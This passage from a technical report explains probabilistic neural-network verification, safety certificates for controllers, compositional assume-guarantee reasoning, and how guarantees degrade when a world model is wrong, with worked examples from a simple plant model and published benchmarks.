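| ACAS Xu (VNN-COMP) | 5 | 10.2 | 92.5 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| Aircraft taxiing (VNN-COMP) | 4 | 20.0 | 100 | 95.0 | 81.7 |

Splitting the inputs is better when there are four or five of them, but splitting the neurons is clearly better when there are hundreds or thousands of inputs. Even so, the better version of BaB-prob decided only a third of the problems on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The noise was also small; for MNIST, 99.7 per cent of it lay within a radius of 0.02 of the original image. The VNN-COMP rows use networks from the competition but not its original questions, so they cannot be compared with the official rankings.

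### Does sampling spoil the guarantee?

Splitting on neurons produces regions with slanted sides, and their probabilities take a lot of computation. Boetius and colleagues gave this as their reason for staying with boxes. Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks if it has the exact probabilities of these regions. In the experiments, the program instead estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples, so the verdicts in the table are statistical.

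The calculated risk of a wrong verdict depends on how far the estimated total is from the threshold and on how the probability is spread over the branches. Suppose the estimated lower bound is 0.96 and the threshold is 0.95. If all the probability is in one branch, the calculated risk is below 10⁻⁵⁰. If it is spread over very many small branches, each with its own sampling error, the risk rises to about 0.6 per cent. In the experiments, the calculated confidence exceeded 99.99 per cent for more than 99.5 per cent of the decided problems, and the rest still counted as successes.

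Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. The formula assumes a single comparison with the threshold, but the program compares after every split and stops when the result appears to meet it, which makes a false success more likely. The formula also requires the true branch probabilities, while the program uses estimates.

Once the guarantee is statistical, a much simpler alternative is to draw random inputs, run the network on them and count the unsafe outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples, about 50,000 runs are enough to estimate the probability of an unsafe output to within one percentage point with 99.99 per cent confidence, whatever the network's size. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool as the ground truth when they checked BaB-prob on toy networks. Their algorithm will have an advantage over sampling when someone calculates the branch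 probabilities exactly, or at least bounds them soundly, with an acceptable amount of computation.

Sound bounds are most useful for very small probabilities. A few thousand random runs can be convincing when the threshold is 0.95, but they would take far too long to check for one failure in a billion, as with the simulators for Markov chains. When a verifier proves that a large region is safe, the proof covers every input in that region, including those that a sample would almost never contain.

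### From probabilities to averages

The same branches can also bound an expected value. If branch *i* has probability *pᵢ* and the output in it lies between *lᵢ* and *uᵢ*, then

∑ *pᵢ lᵢ* ≤ E[*y*] ≤ ∑ *pᵢ uᵢ*.

In the example with *y* = 0.9 − *h*₁ − *h*₂, the true average is 0.4. With four branches of equal width, the verifier can prove that the average lies between 0.15 and 0.65. Using sixteen branches narrows this range to between 0.3375 and 0.4625. In each case, the verifier proves bounds that hold for all inputs in each branch, then averages those bounds, weighted by the probability of each branch.

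If a cost takes only a few values, bounds on their probabilities are enough to bound the expected cost. Suppose an unsafe output has a cost of 1,000 and a safe one has a cost of 0. After round 5 in the earlier table, the probability of an unsafe output lies between 0.0625 and 0.125, so the expected cost lies between 62.5 and 125. PV's format allows such bounds as requirements because it accepts weighted sums of probabilities.

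A verifier must treat rare inputs more carefully when it bounds an average than when it bounds a probability. An undecided branch with a probability of 10⁻⁹ can change a total probability by at most 10⁻⁹, so a verifier can usually ignore it, but if the cost in that branch could reach 10¹², the branch might add 1,000 to the average. A sound bound on an expected cost therefore needs a limit on the cost everywhere, including the far tail of the distribution. BaB-prob's experiments cut off the outermost 0.3 per cent of the noise, which would be a serious omission if the costs there were unlimited.

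Accuracy is also an average, with each input scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If there are finitely many inputs, running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. For lists of four symbols from an alphabet of 64, that takes about 16.8 million runs. A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, which requires some understanding of how the network reaches its answers.

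Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers to find the largest number in a short list, and compared 102 proof strategies. A strategy might, for example, group all lists with the same largest number and bound the network's worst behaviour within each group. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable pattern, which built up through the calculation, and a short proof has to use the worst case for each of them. This is discouraging for larger networks, where much more of the calculation is unexplained.

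### Certificates for networks that act over time

Because each action of a controller network changes its next input, verifying one use at a time is not enough. Splitting up every possible run would be impractical, so engineers look for a function of the state whose value limits what can happen later. Each of the three kinds of requirement has its own set of conditions. In the table, *x*₀ is the initial state, *x′* is the next state, E is the average over the next state, and *c* is a nonnegative cost.

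| Function | Conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function *B* | *B*(*x*₀) ≤ 0; *B*(*x*) > 0 in unsafe states; if *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *B*(*x′*) ≤ 0 for every possible *x′* | No run enters an unsafe state |
| Nonnegative supermartingale *V* | *V*(*x*) ≥ 0 everywhere; *V*(*x*) ≥ 1 in unsafe states; *V*(*x*) ≥ E[*V*(*x′*)] in all other states | The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most *V*(*x*₀) |
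| Cost function *V* | *V*(*x*) ≥ 0 and *V*(*x*) ≥ *c*(*x*) + E[*V*(*x′*)] everywhere | The expected total cost is at most *V*(*x*₀) |

The states with *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant, written as a region in a continuous space. A supermartingale is a quantity that, on average, never increases from one step to the next. Its value is at least 1 when a run first enters an unsafe state. If this happened with a probability above *V*(*x*₀), the average value would have to be above *V*(*x*₀) as well, which the conditions forbid. For the cost function, applying the inequality repeatedly gives

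*V*(*x*₀) ≥ *c*(*x*₀) + E[*c*(*x*₁)] + … + E[*c*(*xₙ*)] + E[*V*(*xₙ₊₁*)].

The last term is never negative, so *V*(*x*₀) is at least the expected cost of any number of steps.

The plant's certificates from model checking have the same form. The certificate that the accident probability is at most 0.002 is a supermartingale under both of the operator's actions, and the certificate that the expected cost is at most 2.5 is a cost function for the continuing policy. The plant has four states, so a checker can test each inequality separately. For a drone, whose position and speed vary continuously, engineers often train a second neural network to serve as *B* or *V*, and a verifier has to show that the conditions hold in every state.

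This means that even the probability and cost guarantees require a proof over all inputs. The verifier must prove that *V*(*x*) − *c*(*x*) − E[*V*(*x′*)] is nonnegative for all *x*. It can bound the average E[*V*(*x′*)] from above by dividing the possible disturbances into branches, as for any other expected value. The proof fails if even one state violates the inequality, however unlikely the system is to reach that state.

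One of BaB-prob's best results therefore does not yield a certificate. VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark contains certificate networks for control systems, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Both versions of BaB-prob decided all the problems that Wang and Tsiotras derived from it, in 9 and 13 seconds on average, while PV decided 92 per cent. But these problems only concerned whether a condition holds with probability at least 0.95. If the condition fails in one state in 20, a run may enter such a state at any step, and the argument from each step to the next no longer holds.

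Proofs of the full conditions exist for small systems. Another benchmark in Kaulen and colleagues' report concerns a drone flying in a vertical plane. The network has 275 parameters and six inputs, and the verifier must prove that a Lyapunov function, whose value should fall as the drone approaches its target state, does fall throughout a region. The α,β-CROWN team says that a new way of discarding parts of the search reduced both the size of such problems and the running time by more than half. But the benchmark uses a small neural network to approximate the drone's physics, so the proof applies to the approximation.

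### The distance to a language model

None of these methods can verify a frontier language model's behaviour, either for all prompts or on average. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2.3 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in VNN-COMP. That transformer runs once to choose one of ten labels, whereas a language model runs again for each token (a word or part of one) in its answer, with the previous tokens added to its input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

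Better algorithms and faster hardware would narrow only part of this gap, because a verifier also needs a formula for the property it checks. In the benchmarks, the formula states that one score stays above another or that a number stays within a range. No such formula exists for most harms that a language model could cause.

Statistical guarantees remain feasible for networks of any size. A tester can draw prompts from a chosen distribution, have people or another model judge the answers, and calculate an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers with a stated confidence. That limit depends on the choice of prompts and on the judges, and it cannot establish that the rate is zero.

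## Combining proofs about components into a proof about the system

A system of ten components with 100 states each can have up to 10²⁰ combined states, while the separate components have only 1,000 in total. Engineers therefore try to verify each component alone and use the results to derive a guarantee for the system. How much weaker this guarantee is than one proved directly on the whole system depends on the kind of requirement.

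### Invariants and the assumptions behind them

If each of a thousand invariants holds in every reachable state of a system, so does their conjunction. Combining proofs about components is harder because a component rarely meets its requirement in every environment. The plant, for example, avoids accidents only if the response to every warning is "halt".

Assume-guarantee rules handle such dependencies. The simplest one concerns two components, M₁ and M₂, that run in parallel. It uses an assumption A to prove an invariant P:

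- M₂ satisfies A in any surroundings.
- M₁ satisfies P in any surroundings that satisfy A.
- Therefore, M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

Suppose a control program replaces the plant's operator. M₁ is the plant, M₂ is the program, A requires "halt" after every warning, and P is the invariant that the plant never enters Accident. The search under the halting policy has already shown that the plant satisfies P if A holds, so we only need to check A on the program alone. If the program has 10,000 states, the model checker does not have to build the 40,000 combinations of those states with the plant's four.

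The assumption must be strong enough to imply P and weak enough for M₂ to satisfy. A complete description of M₂ would meet both requirements, but using it would save no work. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) identifies finding small assumptions as the main challenge in automating the method.

### When two components rely on each other

Suppose two pumps feed the same pipe, and each pump's controller can keep its own pressure within a limit only while the other controller does the same. Neither controller's safety proof can come first, because each proof assumes the other's conclusion.

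The circular argument is still valid if both pressures start within their limits and each controller's guarantee for step *n* depends on the other pump only up to step *n* − 1. If either pressure ever exceeded its limit, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both pressures would have been within their limits at every earlier step, so both guarantees would apply to that step and rule out the violation. The conditions *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 1 in Bradley's second program support each other in the same way.

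The argument fails without the one-step delay. If each guarantee for step *n* depends on the other pump's pressure at step *n*, both pressures can exceed their limits at once without contradicting either proof. The argument also fails for requirements that have no first violation. Suppose each of two programs is guaranteed to send a message eventually if the other does. If both wait forever, neither sends a message, but both conditional guarantees still hold.

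### Adding up probabilities of failure

For probabilities, the basic tool is the union bound. If Fᵢ is the event that part *i* fails, then

Pr(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ Pr(F₁) + Pr(F₂) + … + Pr(Fₙ).

The sum of the parts' failure probabilities counts each outcome once for every part that fails in it, so it can overestimate the probability that any part fails but never underestimate it. If each of 1,000 parts fails with probability at most 10⁻⁶, the probability that any of them fails is at most 10⁻³, however the failures depend on each other. If each part fails with probability exactly 10⁻⁶ and the failures are independent, the true value is about 0.0009995, so the bound is almost exact. If the parts only fail together, the true value is 10⁻⁶, and the bound is 1,000 times too high.

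If every part has a failure probability of 0, so does the system, however many parts it has. A positive limit on the system's failure probability has to be divided among the parts. If the limit is 0.001 and the system has a million parts, each part is allowed an average failure probability of one in a billion, which is very hard to establish by simulation.

The bound can also exceed 1, which makes it useless. For 1,000 copies of the plant under the continuing policy, it is 1,000/901, or about 1.11. The true probability of at least one accident is about 67 per cent if the copies are independent, but only 0.11 per cent if a shared cause makes them all have accidents in the same runs.

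### Redundancy and common causes

A redundant system fails only if all its parts fail. If two parts each fail with probability 10⁻³ and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻⁶. Without independence, the guaranteed upper bound is only 10⁻³, because the parts might always fail together, so the second part doesn't improve the guarantee even if it helps in practice.

Dalrymple and colleagues use this calculation to show how knowing a system's structure can strengthen test results. If two redundant components each have a failure rate of at most 1/*n*, and the failures are independent, the rate at which both fail is at most 1/*n*². They suggest applying it to vehicles that detect objects with laser scanners, cameras and radar, and to groups of models that screen inputs for malicious content. The mathematics is correct and they state the independence condition, but their examples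 may not meet it.

Suppose it is foggy 1 per cent of the time. Each of two sensors misses an object with probability 0.1 in fog and never otherwise, and in fog their failures are independent. Each sensor has an overall failure rate of 10⁻³, but both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ expected if their failures were independent overall. Using different types of sensor reduces the effect of fog, but the sensors may still share a power supply or the software that merges their readings.

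Independence is also hard to test. About 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 10⁻³ with 95 per cent confidence, but directly confirming a joint rate of at most 10⁻⁶ takes about three million. Assuming independence avoids nearly all of those trials, but it leaves the joint rate without the direct evidence they would have provided.

For models that screen malicious inputs, the assumption is even less plausible. An attacker can search for an input that every model misses, and models with similar training data are likely to share weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that empirical evaluations are likely to be inadequate when people or other AI systems try to defeat the safety measures. They also suggest that a similar approach might work inside a single network, if interpretability research can break it into parts. Such parts would share their training and often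 their inputs, so their independence would need its own evidence.

An engineer can include a known common cause in the world model. If the state includes fog, a model checker would calculate 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶. The proof does not cover causes that nobody thought of. Invariants avoid this problem when one of the two parts can never fail, because the redundant pair can then never fail either, whatever links the parts.

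### Expected costs add up

The expected value of a sum is exactly the sum of the expected values, even when the quantities depend on each other, whereas the union bound is only an inequality. For 1,000 copies of the plant under the continuing policy, the expected number of accidents is 1.11, whether the accidents are independent or all happen in the same runs. The expected total cost is likewise 1,000 times the expected cost of one plant.

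Adding the components' expected-cost bounds gives a bound for the system only if the system's cost is the sum of the component costs. Suppose harm worth a million occurs only when two redundant sensors both fail. Neither sensor causes any of that harm by failing alone, so the expected harm is a million times the probability that both fail. For sensors that each fail with probability 10⁻³, this is 1 if the failures are independent and up to 1,000 if they are not.

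Another difficulty is that how much a component adds to the system's expected cost depends on how often, and in which state, the rest of the system enters it. Each warning costs the plant 10 on average if the operator continues. If Running led to Warning with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, and to Finished with probability 0.8, a warning would still cost 10 on average, but the expected cost of a run would rise from 2.22 to 3.74.

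Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, give a formula that takes this into account. Suppose a run enters part A at *i*, passes into part B at *k* and leaves B at *j*. Let P be the probability of passing from a given entrance to a given exit, and let C be the cost of the runs that do so, weighted by their probabilities. Then

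C(*i*, *j*) = ∑ₖ [P_A(*i*, *k*) · C_B(*k*, *j*) + C_A(*i*, *k*) · P_B(*k*, *j*)].

For the halting policy, let A be Running and B be Warning. The route through Warning contributes 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1, and the direct route to Finished contributes 0.9, so the total is 3, as before. If the components form a loop, a system of linear equations replaces the sum. In either case, the engineer needs to know each component's expected cost and the probability of reaching each exit from each entrance.

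### Assumptions with probabilities

Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu introduced assume-guarantee rules for probabilistic systems in 2010. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, illustrate them with an unreliable sender, broadcast channel and receiver:

- The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
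- If the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

The three components together therefore deliver the message with probability at least 0.7. This bound already covers the whole route, so it does not have to be multiplied by 0.8.

A model checker checks one of the conditional statements by looking for a policy that meets the assumption's bound but violates the guarantee's bound. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) explains that the statement is true exactly when no such policy exists. The search is a multi-objective problem because it places conditions on two probabilities under the same policy.

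Suppose the plant's control program misreads each warning with probability 0.01. If it misreads a warning, it chooses "continue". Otherwise, it halts the plant and never continues again. This is the earlier policy that continues at one warning in 100. The program can continue only if it misreads the first warning, so the probability that it ever continues is at most 0.01 in any surroundings. This bound is the assumption for the plant.

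The worst policy that satisfies the assumption continues at the first warning with probability 0.1 and always continues at later warnings. Only one run in ten produces a warning, so the probability of ever continuing is exactly 0.01. An accident then follows with probability 10/901, so the rule gives an upper bound of 0.00011 on the accident probability. This bound is valid but 11 times the true probability of about 0.00001, mainly because the assumption does not include how rare warnings are.

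A more detailed assumption would give a tighter bound, but someone has to find it. Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues note that experts often have ideas about suitable assumptions, but that this framework cannot always generate them automatically. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* reports that methods for learning assumptions may never finish, partly because the rules are incomplete, meaning that a system can meet its requirement even though no assumption of the permitted form proves it. Assumptions can also be simplified probabilistic models that cover all of a component's behaviour. Mertens and colleagues point out that this style is complete, so a suitable assumption exists for every requirement that the system meets.

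Mertens and colleagues also extend the rules to components with uncertain probabilities, where the usual way of combining intervals can invalidate the proof. Suppose two components each fail with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying the end points gives a range of 0.16 to 0.36 for each of the four joint outcomes. These ranges allow a probability of 0.34 that both fail, 0.34 that only the first fails, and 0.16 for each of the other outcomes. The first component would then fail with probability 0.68, above its limit of 0.6. Mertens and colleagues obtain valid rules for intervals by combining the components more carefully and letting the unknown probabilities vary with the history of the run.

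### Policies that see the whole system

In a model of several components, a policy can depend on events that a real component could not observe. Suppose one component tosses a fair coin in secret and another guesses the result. In the combined model, a policy can base the guess on the result and always be correct, whereas a real guesser would be right half the time.

If a correct guess is a security breach, the model checker reports a breach with probability 1, which is safe but too pessimistic. If a correct guess is the goal, it reports a success that the real components could not achieve.

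The example also shows why local probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. Under this policy, the coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and the guesser chooses heads with probability 0.5, but they always agree. The policy makes the components dependent even though the coin toss is fair.

Assume-guarantee rules avoid this mistake by converting the policy for the system into a policy for each component, which Mertens and colleagues call a projection. In the guesser's projection, the hidden coin becomes a random choice by the guesser's own policy. A projection preserves the probabilities of the component's own events, but not how they relate to hidden events in other components. Each component's proof must therefore cover policies that choose at random and remember the past. Limiting each component's policy to what the component can observe would be more realistic, but in general no algorithm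 can compute the worst case over such policies.

### Passing Pareto curves between parts

When parts run one after another, only one is active at a time, so hidden events in the others are not a problem. Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues describe such systems with string diagrams, in which wires connect boxes that represent MDPs with entrances and exits. Wires can lead backwards, so the combined system can contain loops.

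The best policy inside a part depends on what comes after it. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching*, give the example of a part with two exits. One policy reaches them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, the other with 0.6 and 0.2. The table shows the overall probability of success for two possible continuations:

| Success after exit 1 | Success after exit 2 | First policy | Second policy |
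|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

We cannot discard either policy until we know the continuation. The analysis of a part therefore has to return its Pareto curve, which contains the combinations of exit probabilities where no policy can improve one without worsening another.

The 2023 method keeps the results of every policy that no other policy clearly beats. Their number can be enormous, so *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) encloses each Pareto curve of these results between a lower and an upper approximation. Each approximation becomes a small MDP with one action per corner point, which replaces the original part in the next calculation. The caching paper instead first estimates the value of each exit from what follows it, then runs value iteration on the part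 for those values only. It can also store the results and reuse them for similar values.

The table compares these methods with checking the whole system at once. The papers used different computers, so only the times within a row are comparable.

| Method | Model | States | Whole system | By parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All useful policies (2023) | Packet transmission | 250,000 | 56–65 s | 1–3 s |
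| All useful policies (2023) | Patrol of a neighbourhood | 100 million | over 20 min | 22 s |
| Pareto curves (2024) | Chain of 2,000 rooms | 21 million | 258 s | 11–22 s |
| Pareto curves (2024) | One-way grid, 250 × 250 rooms | 660 million | out of memory | 58–141 s |
| Pareto curves (2024) | Two-way grid, 200 × 200 rooms | 3.4 million | 145 s | over 15 min |
| Values from what follows (2024) | Two-way grid, 200 × 200 rooms | 3.4 million | 126 s | 187 s |

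Much of the gain comes from analysing identical parts only once. In the 2023 experiments, disguising some copies as different parts raised the time for one patrol model from 21 seconds to 42 and then 83. Splitting a system too finely can also make the analysis too slow. The packet models timed out after 20 minutes when the tool divided them into individual states. The two-way grids are difficult because their rooms have more than three exits, so approximating the Pareto curves takes a lot of computation. These benchmarks are all invented and have a clear repeating structure, so the speed-ups may not carry over to systems without one.

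Loops can also magnify small errors. In an example from Watanabe and colleagues, the probability of reaching the goal in one pass lies between 0.001 and 0.009, and the system repeats the loop with probability 0.99. Dividing by 1 − 0.99 gives an overall probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The bounds are still correct, but the gap between them has grown from 0.008 for one part to 0.8 for the system. Connecting parts can also create new end components, which is why the caching method is not guaranteed to finish.

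*Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) applies string diagrams to the qualitative requirement that a system return to a goal infinitely often with probability 1. One of its two approaches solves each part separately and combines the solutions. In a finite MDP, the answer depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, so this approach does not need the numerical trade-offs in a Pareto curve. Extending string diagrams to parts that run in parallel was still an open problem in the caching paper, so such systems still need assume-guarantee rules.

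### Components without a specification

All these methods need a statement to prove about each component. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry point out in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* that learned components often lack one. An object detector should report every pedestrian, but nobody can define a pedestrian as a formula over pixels. Proving that small changes to an image don't change the detector's answer is not enough, because the original answer may be wrong.

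One response is to specify the whole system instead. The requirement that a car never hits an obstacle refers to positions and speeds, which a simulator can calculate without a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels. Engineers can then search for simulated scenes in which the car crashes, although finding none does not prove that the requirement always holds. This approach removes the need for the missing specification but gives up the main advantage of composition, because engineers have to analyse the detector, the controller and the road together.

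Another response is to infer the detector's contract from the system's requirement. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, needs 40 metres to stop, and brakes as soon as its detector reports an obstacle. If the detector has a range of 60 metres and checks ten images per second, it has about ten chances to report a stationary obstacle in time. The inferred contract is that it must detect the obstacle in at least one of these images. This is much weaker than requiring a correct answer for every image, but an engineer can still prove that the car stops in time if the detector meets the contract. Mertens and colleagues list autonomous systems with deep neural networks among the successful applications of assume-guarantee reasoning.

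Checking whether the detector meets the contract still requires testing it on images in which somebody has labelled the obstacles. If it misses an obstacle in 10 per cent of images and the errors are independent, it misses the obstacle in all ten images with probability 10⁻¹⁰. But successive images show the same obstacle in the same light, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. Without further evidence about how the errors are related, the guaranteed upper bound on this probability is 0.1.

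## What happens to each guarantee when the world model is wrong

A proof about the modeled plant applies to the real plant only as far as the world model is accurate. The model can have the right steps but the wrong probabilities, or it can lack a step that the real plant can take. An invariant still holds if only the probabilities are wrong, but it is no longer guaranteed if a step is missing. Wrong probabilities can change an expected cost a great deal, while a missing step that is rare often hardly affects it.

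### Wrong numbers and missing steps

Let *q* be the probability that "continue" leads to an accident. The continuing policy then has an expected cost of (1 + 100*q*)/(0.9 + 0.1*q*). In the model, *q* is 0.01 and the expected cost is 2.22. If the true value is 0.03, the expected cost is 4.43, which exceeds halting's unchanged cost of 3. Continuing violates the required bound of 2.5 once *q* exceeds about 0.0125, and halting has the lower expected cost once *q* exceeds about 0.017. The results for the invariant don't change, because halting still excludes accidents and continuing still allows them.

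Now suppose that *q* is 0.01 after all, but "halt" fails once in 10,000 uses, and the plant then enters Accident at the usual cost of 1,000. The model doesn't include this failure. The proof that the halting policy never causes an accident therefore doesn't apply to the real plant, and no other policy satisfies the invariant either. The expected cost of halting rises only from 3 to 3.01.

| Real plant | Policy | Never Accident | Accident probability | Expected cost |
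|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | Always halt | holds | 0 | 3 |
| As modelled | Always continue | fails | 0.00111 | 2.22 |
| *q* is 0.03 | Always halt | holds | 0 | 3 |
| *q* is 0.03 | Always continue | fails | 0.00332 | 4.43 |
| "Halt" can fail | Always halt | fails | 0.00001 | 3.01 |
| "Halt" can fail | Always continue | fails | 0.00111 | 2.22 |

The table supports the view of Chatterjee and colleagues that qualitative answers remain correct despite errors in the probabilities, but only when the errors don't change which transitions have nonzero probability. Raising a transition's probability from 0 to 10⁻⁴ is a tiny numerical change, but it adds an edge to the graph.

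The expected cost of halting barely changed because the missing step was rare, its cost was moderate and the run ended soon afterwards. If an accident cost a billion, the same missing step would raise the expected cost from 3 to about 10,003. If a failed "halt" left the plant in a state that costs 1 per step forever, the expected cost would be infinite.

Probabilities can also jump after a small change in the model if the system runs without a time limit. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all, and 0 otherwise. In a finite model, such jumps happen only when the set of possible transitions (the support) changes. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The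 Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, note that tools for models with unknown parameters therefore usually consider only parameter values that keep this set the same.

### How small errors add up

Even small errors in the model's probabilities accumulate over a long run. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one in total variation distance, meaning that the probabilities they give to any set of next states differ by at most ε. Each step costs between 0 and *c*, and costs are discounted by a factor γ below 1 per step, so the total discounted cost is at most *c*/(1 − γ).

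For a fixed policy, let *V* be the true expected cost from each state and *V̂* the cost according to the model. With E for the true average over next states and Ê for the model's average,

*V*(*s*) − *V̂*(*s*) = γ E[*V* − *V̂*] + γ (E[*V̂*] − Ê[*V̂*]).

Let Δ be the largest gap between *V* and *V̂* in any state. The first term is at most γΔ. The second is at most γε*c*/(1 − γ), because moving a probability of ε between states changes an average by at most ε times the range of the values. So Δ ≤ γΔ + γε*c*/(1 − γ), and solving for Δ gives

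Δ ≤ γε*c*/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99, the limit is 9,900 ε*c*. An error of ε = 10⁻⁴ per step can therefore shift the expected cost by up to 0.99*c*, out of a maximum of 100*c*. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 99*c*, almost the entire range, so the cost computed from the model guarantees almost nothing about the real cost. The denominator is squared because the model can err at any of the roughly 100 steps that carry weight, and each error can affect the cost of roughly 100 later steps.

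The limit is not overly cautious for small errors. Suppose that in the model a system stays in a cost-free state forever, but the real system has a 10⁻⁴ chance per step of moving to a state that costs *c* per step from then on. The model predicts a cost of 0, while the true expected cost is 0.98*c*.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler rule in a footnote for a proof that covers *n* steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.905. The multiplication requires ε to bound the probability of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε bounds only the overall probability of an error at each step, the union bound still gives 0.9. Reaching 0.999 over 1,000 steps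 requires an ε of about 10⁻⁶.

By the same arithmetic, the two kinds of guarantee give similar limits on the real-world probability of an accident. A proof that accidents are impossible in the model gives a limit of 0.095, and a proof that their probability in the model is at most 0.002 gives a limit of 0.097. These limits are pessimistic because they treat every modelling error as an accident, but improving them requires showing which errors are harmless. Both limits also depend on ε, which no proof inside the model can supply.

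### Intervals learned from data

A robust MDP represents uncertainty about the model's probabilities by replacing each exact distribution with a set of possible ones (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). In the simplest case, an interval MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. The guarantee must hold for the worst choice of probabilities within these limits.

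Value iteration needs only one change, which is to find the worst distribution that the intervals allow before averaging over the next states. The algorithm gives each next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the states with the worst values first, up to their maximum. Repeating this for every state and action in each round leads to a worst-case probability or cost.

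Suppose the modeller doesn't know *q* and estimates it from recorded uses of "continue". The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, turns a count into a confidence interval. The table assumes that one use in 100 caused an accident and that the modeller knows the other probabilities:

| Uses | Accidents | 95% interval for *q* | Accident probability per run | Expected cost |
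|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0048–0.0183 | 0.00053–0.00203 | 1.64–3.14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0081–0.0121 | 0.00090–0.00135 | 2.01–2.46 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.0094–0.0106 | 0.00104–0.00118 | 2.15–2.29 |

Data from 1,000 uses are not enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the continuing policy meets either the accident limit of 0.002 or the cost limit of 2.5, but data from 10,000 uses are enough to show both. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as much data.

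A larger model has many intervals, and all of them must be right at once. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) achieves this with a union bound, dividing the permitted error probability equally among all the random transitions. For a million transitions and 95 per cent confidence overall, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. With the same data, the intervals are then a little under three times as wide as ordinary 95 per cent intervals, and keeping them at the ordinary width requires about eight times as much data for each transition. The higher confidence is therefore a fairly small burden compared with visiting a million transitions often enough.

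Many programs sample, compute the intervals, solve the interval MDP, and sample again if the result is too imprecise. Kueffner and colleagues show that this procedure is usually unsound. An ordinary 95 per cent interval is valid for a number of samples fixed in advance, but these programs stop when the result is precise enough, like a researcher who repeats an experiment until it succeeds. Kueffner and colleagues find this error in six earlier papers and conclude that it invalidates the correctness proofs.

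Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long the sampling continues, so the program can stop at any time. Unlike a union bound over the rounds, it can also use the fact that successive estimates come from the same growing set of samples. Combined with a method that updates values locally during sampling, this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 50 on average compared with the previous state of the art. Much of the earlier need for samples therefore came from loose statistical bounds rather than from the systems themselves.

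The bounds can also be loose because robust value iteration assumes rectangularity, meaning that the opponent's choice in one state does not restrict the choices in others. Without some such assumption, the problem is NP-hard even for convex sets of probabilities, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). But real uncertainties often have a common source. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.7, and harm occurs if it lands heads and then tails. Since both tosses have the same bias, the probability of harm is between 0.21 and 0.25. An interval MDP lets the opponent choose a different bias for each toss, so its range is 0.09 to 0.49. Junges and colleagues consider interval analysis too pessimistic for this reason. They study models that use the same unknown parameter in several places. These models are more accurate but harder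 to solve.

### Steps that nobody has seen

Suppose engineers test the "halt" button 10,000 times and it always works. If the button's true failure probability is 10⁻⁴, they had a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure. The 95 per cent interval for that probability runs from 0 to about 0.00037, and its upper end will stay above 0 however many successful tests the engineers add. The accident probability of the halting policy is then at most 0.00004, and its expected cost is at most 3.04. These bounds are useful, but the invariant remains unproved because the interval includes failure probabilities above 0.

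*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) shows that verification changes when the probability interval for a step includes both 0 and positive values. The opponent can then decide whether the step exists, so the problem becomes a game and needs a more demanding type of automaton for the specification. The paper calls an interval MDP stable if every step is either impossible or has a lower limit above 0. In a stable interval MDP, the opponent can change the probabilities but not the graph, so qualitative questions have the same answers as in an ordinary MDP.

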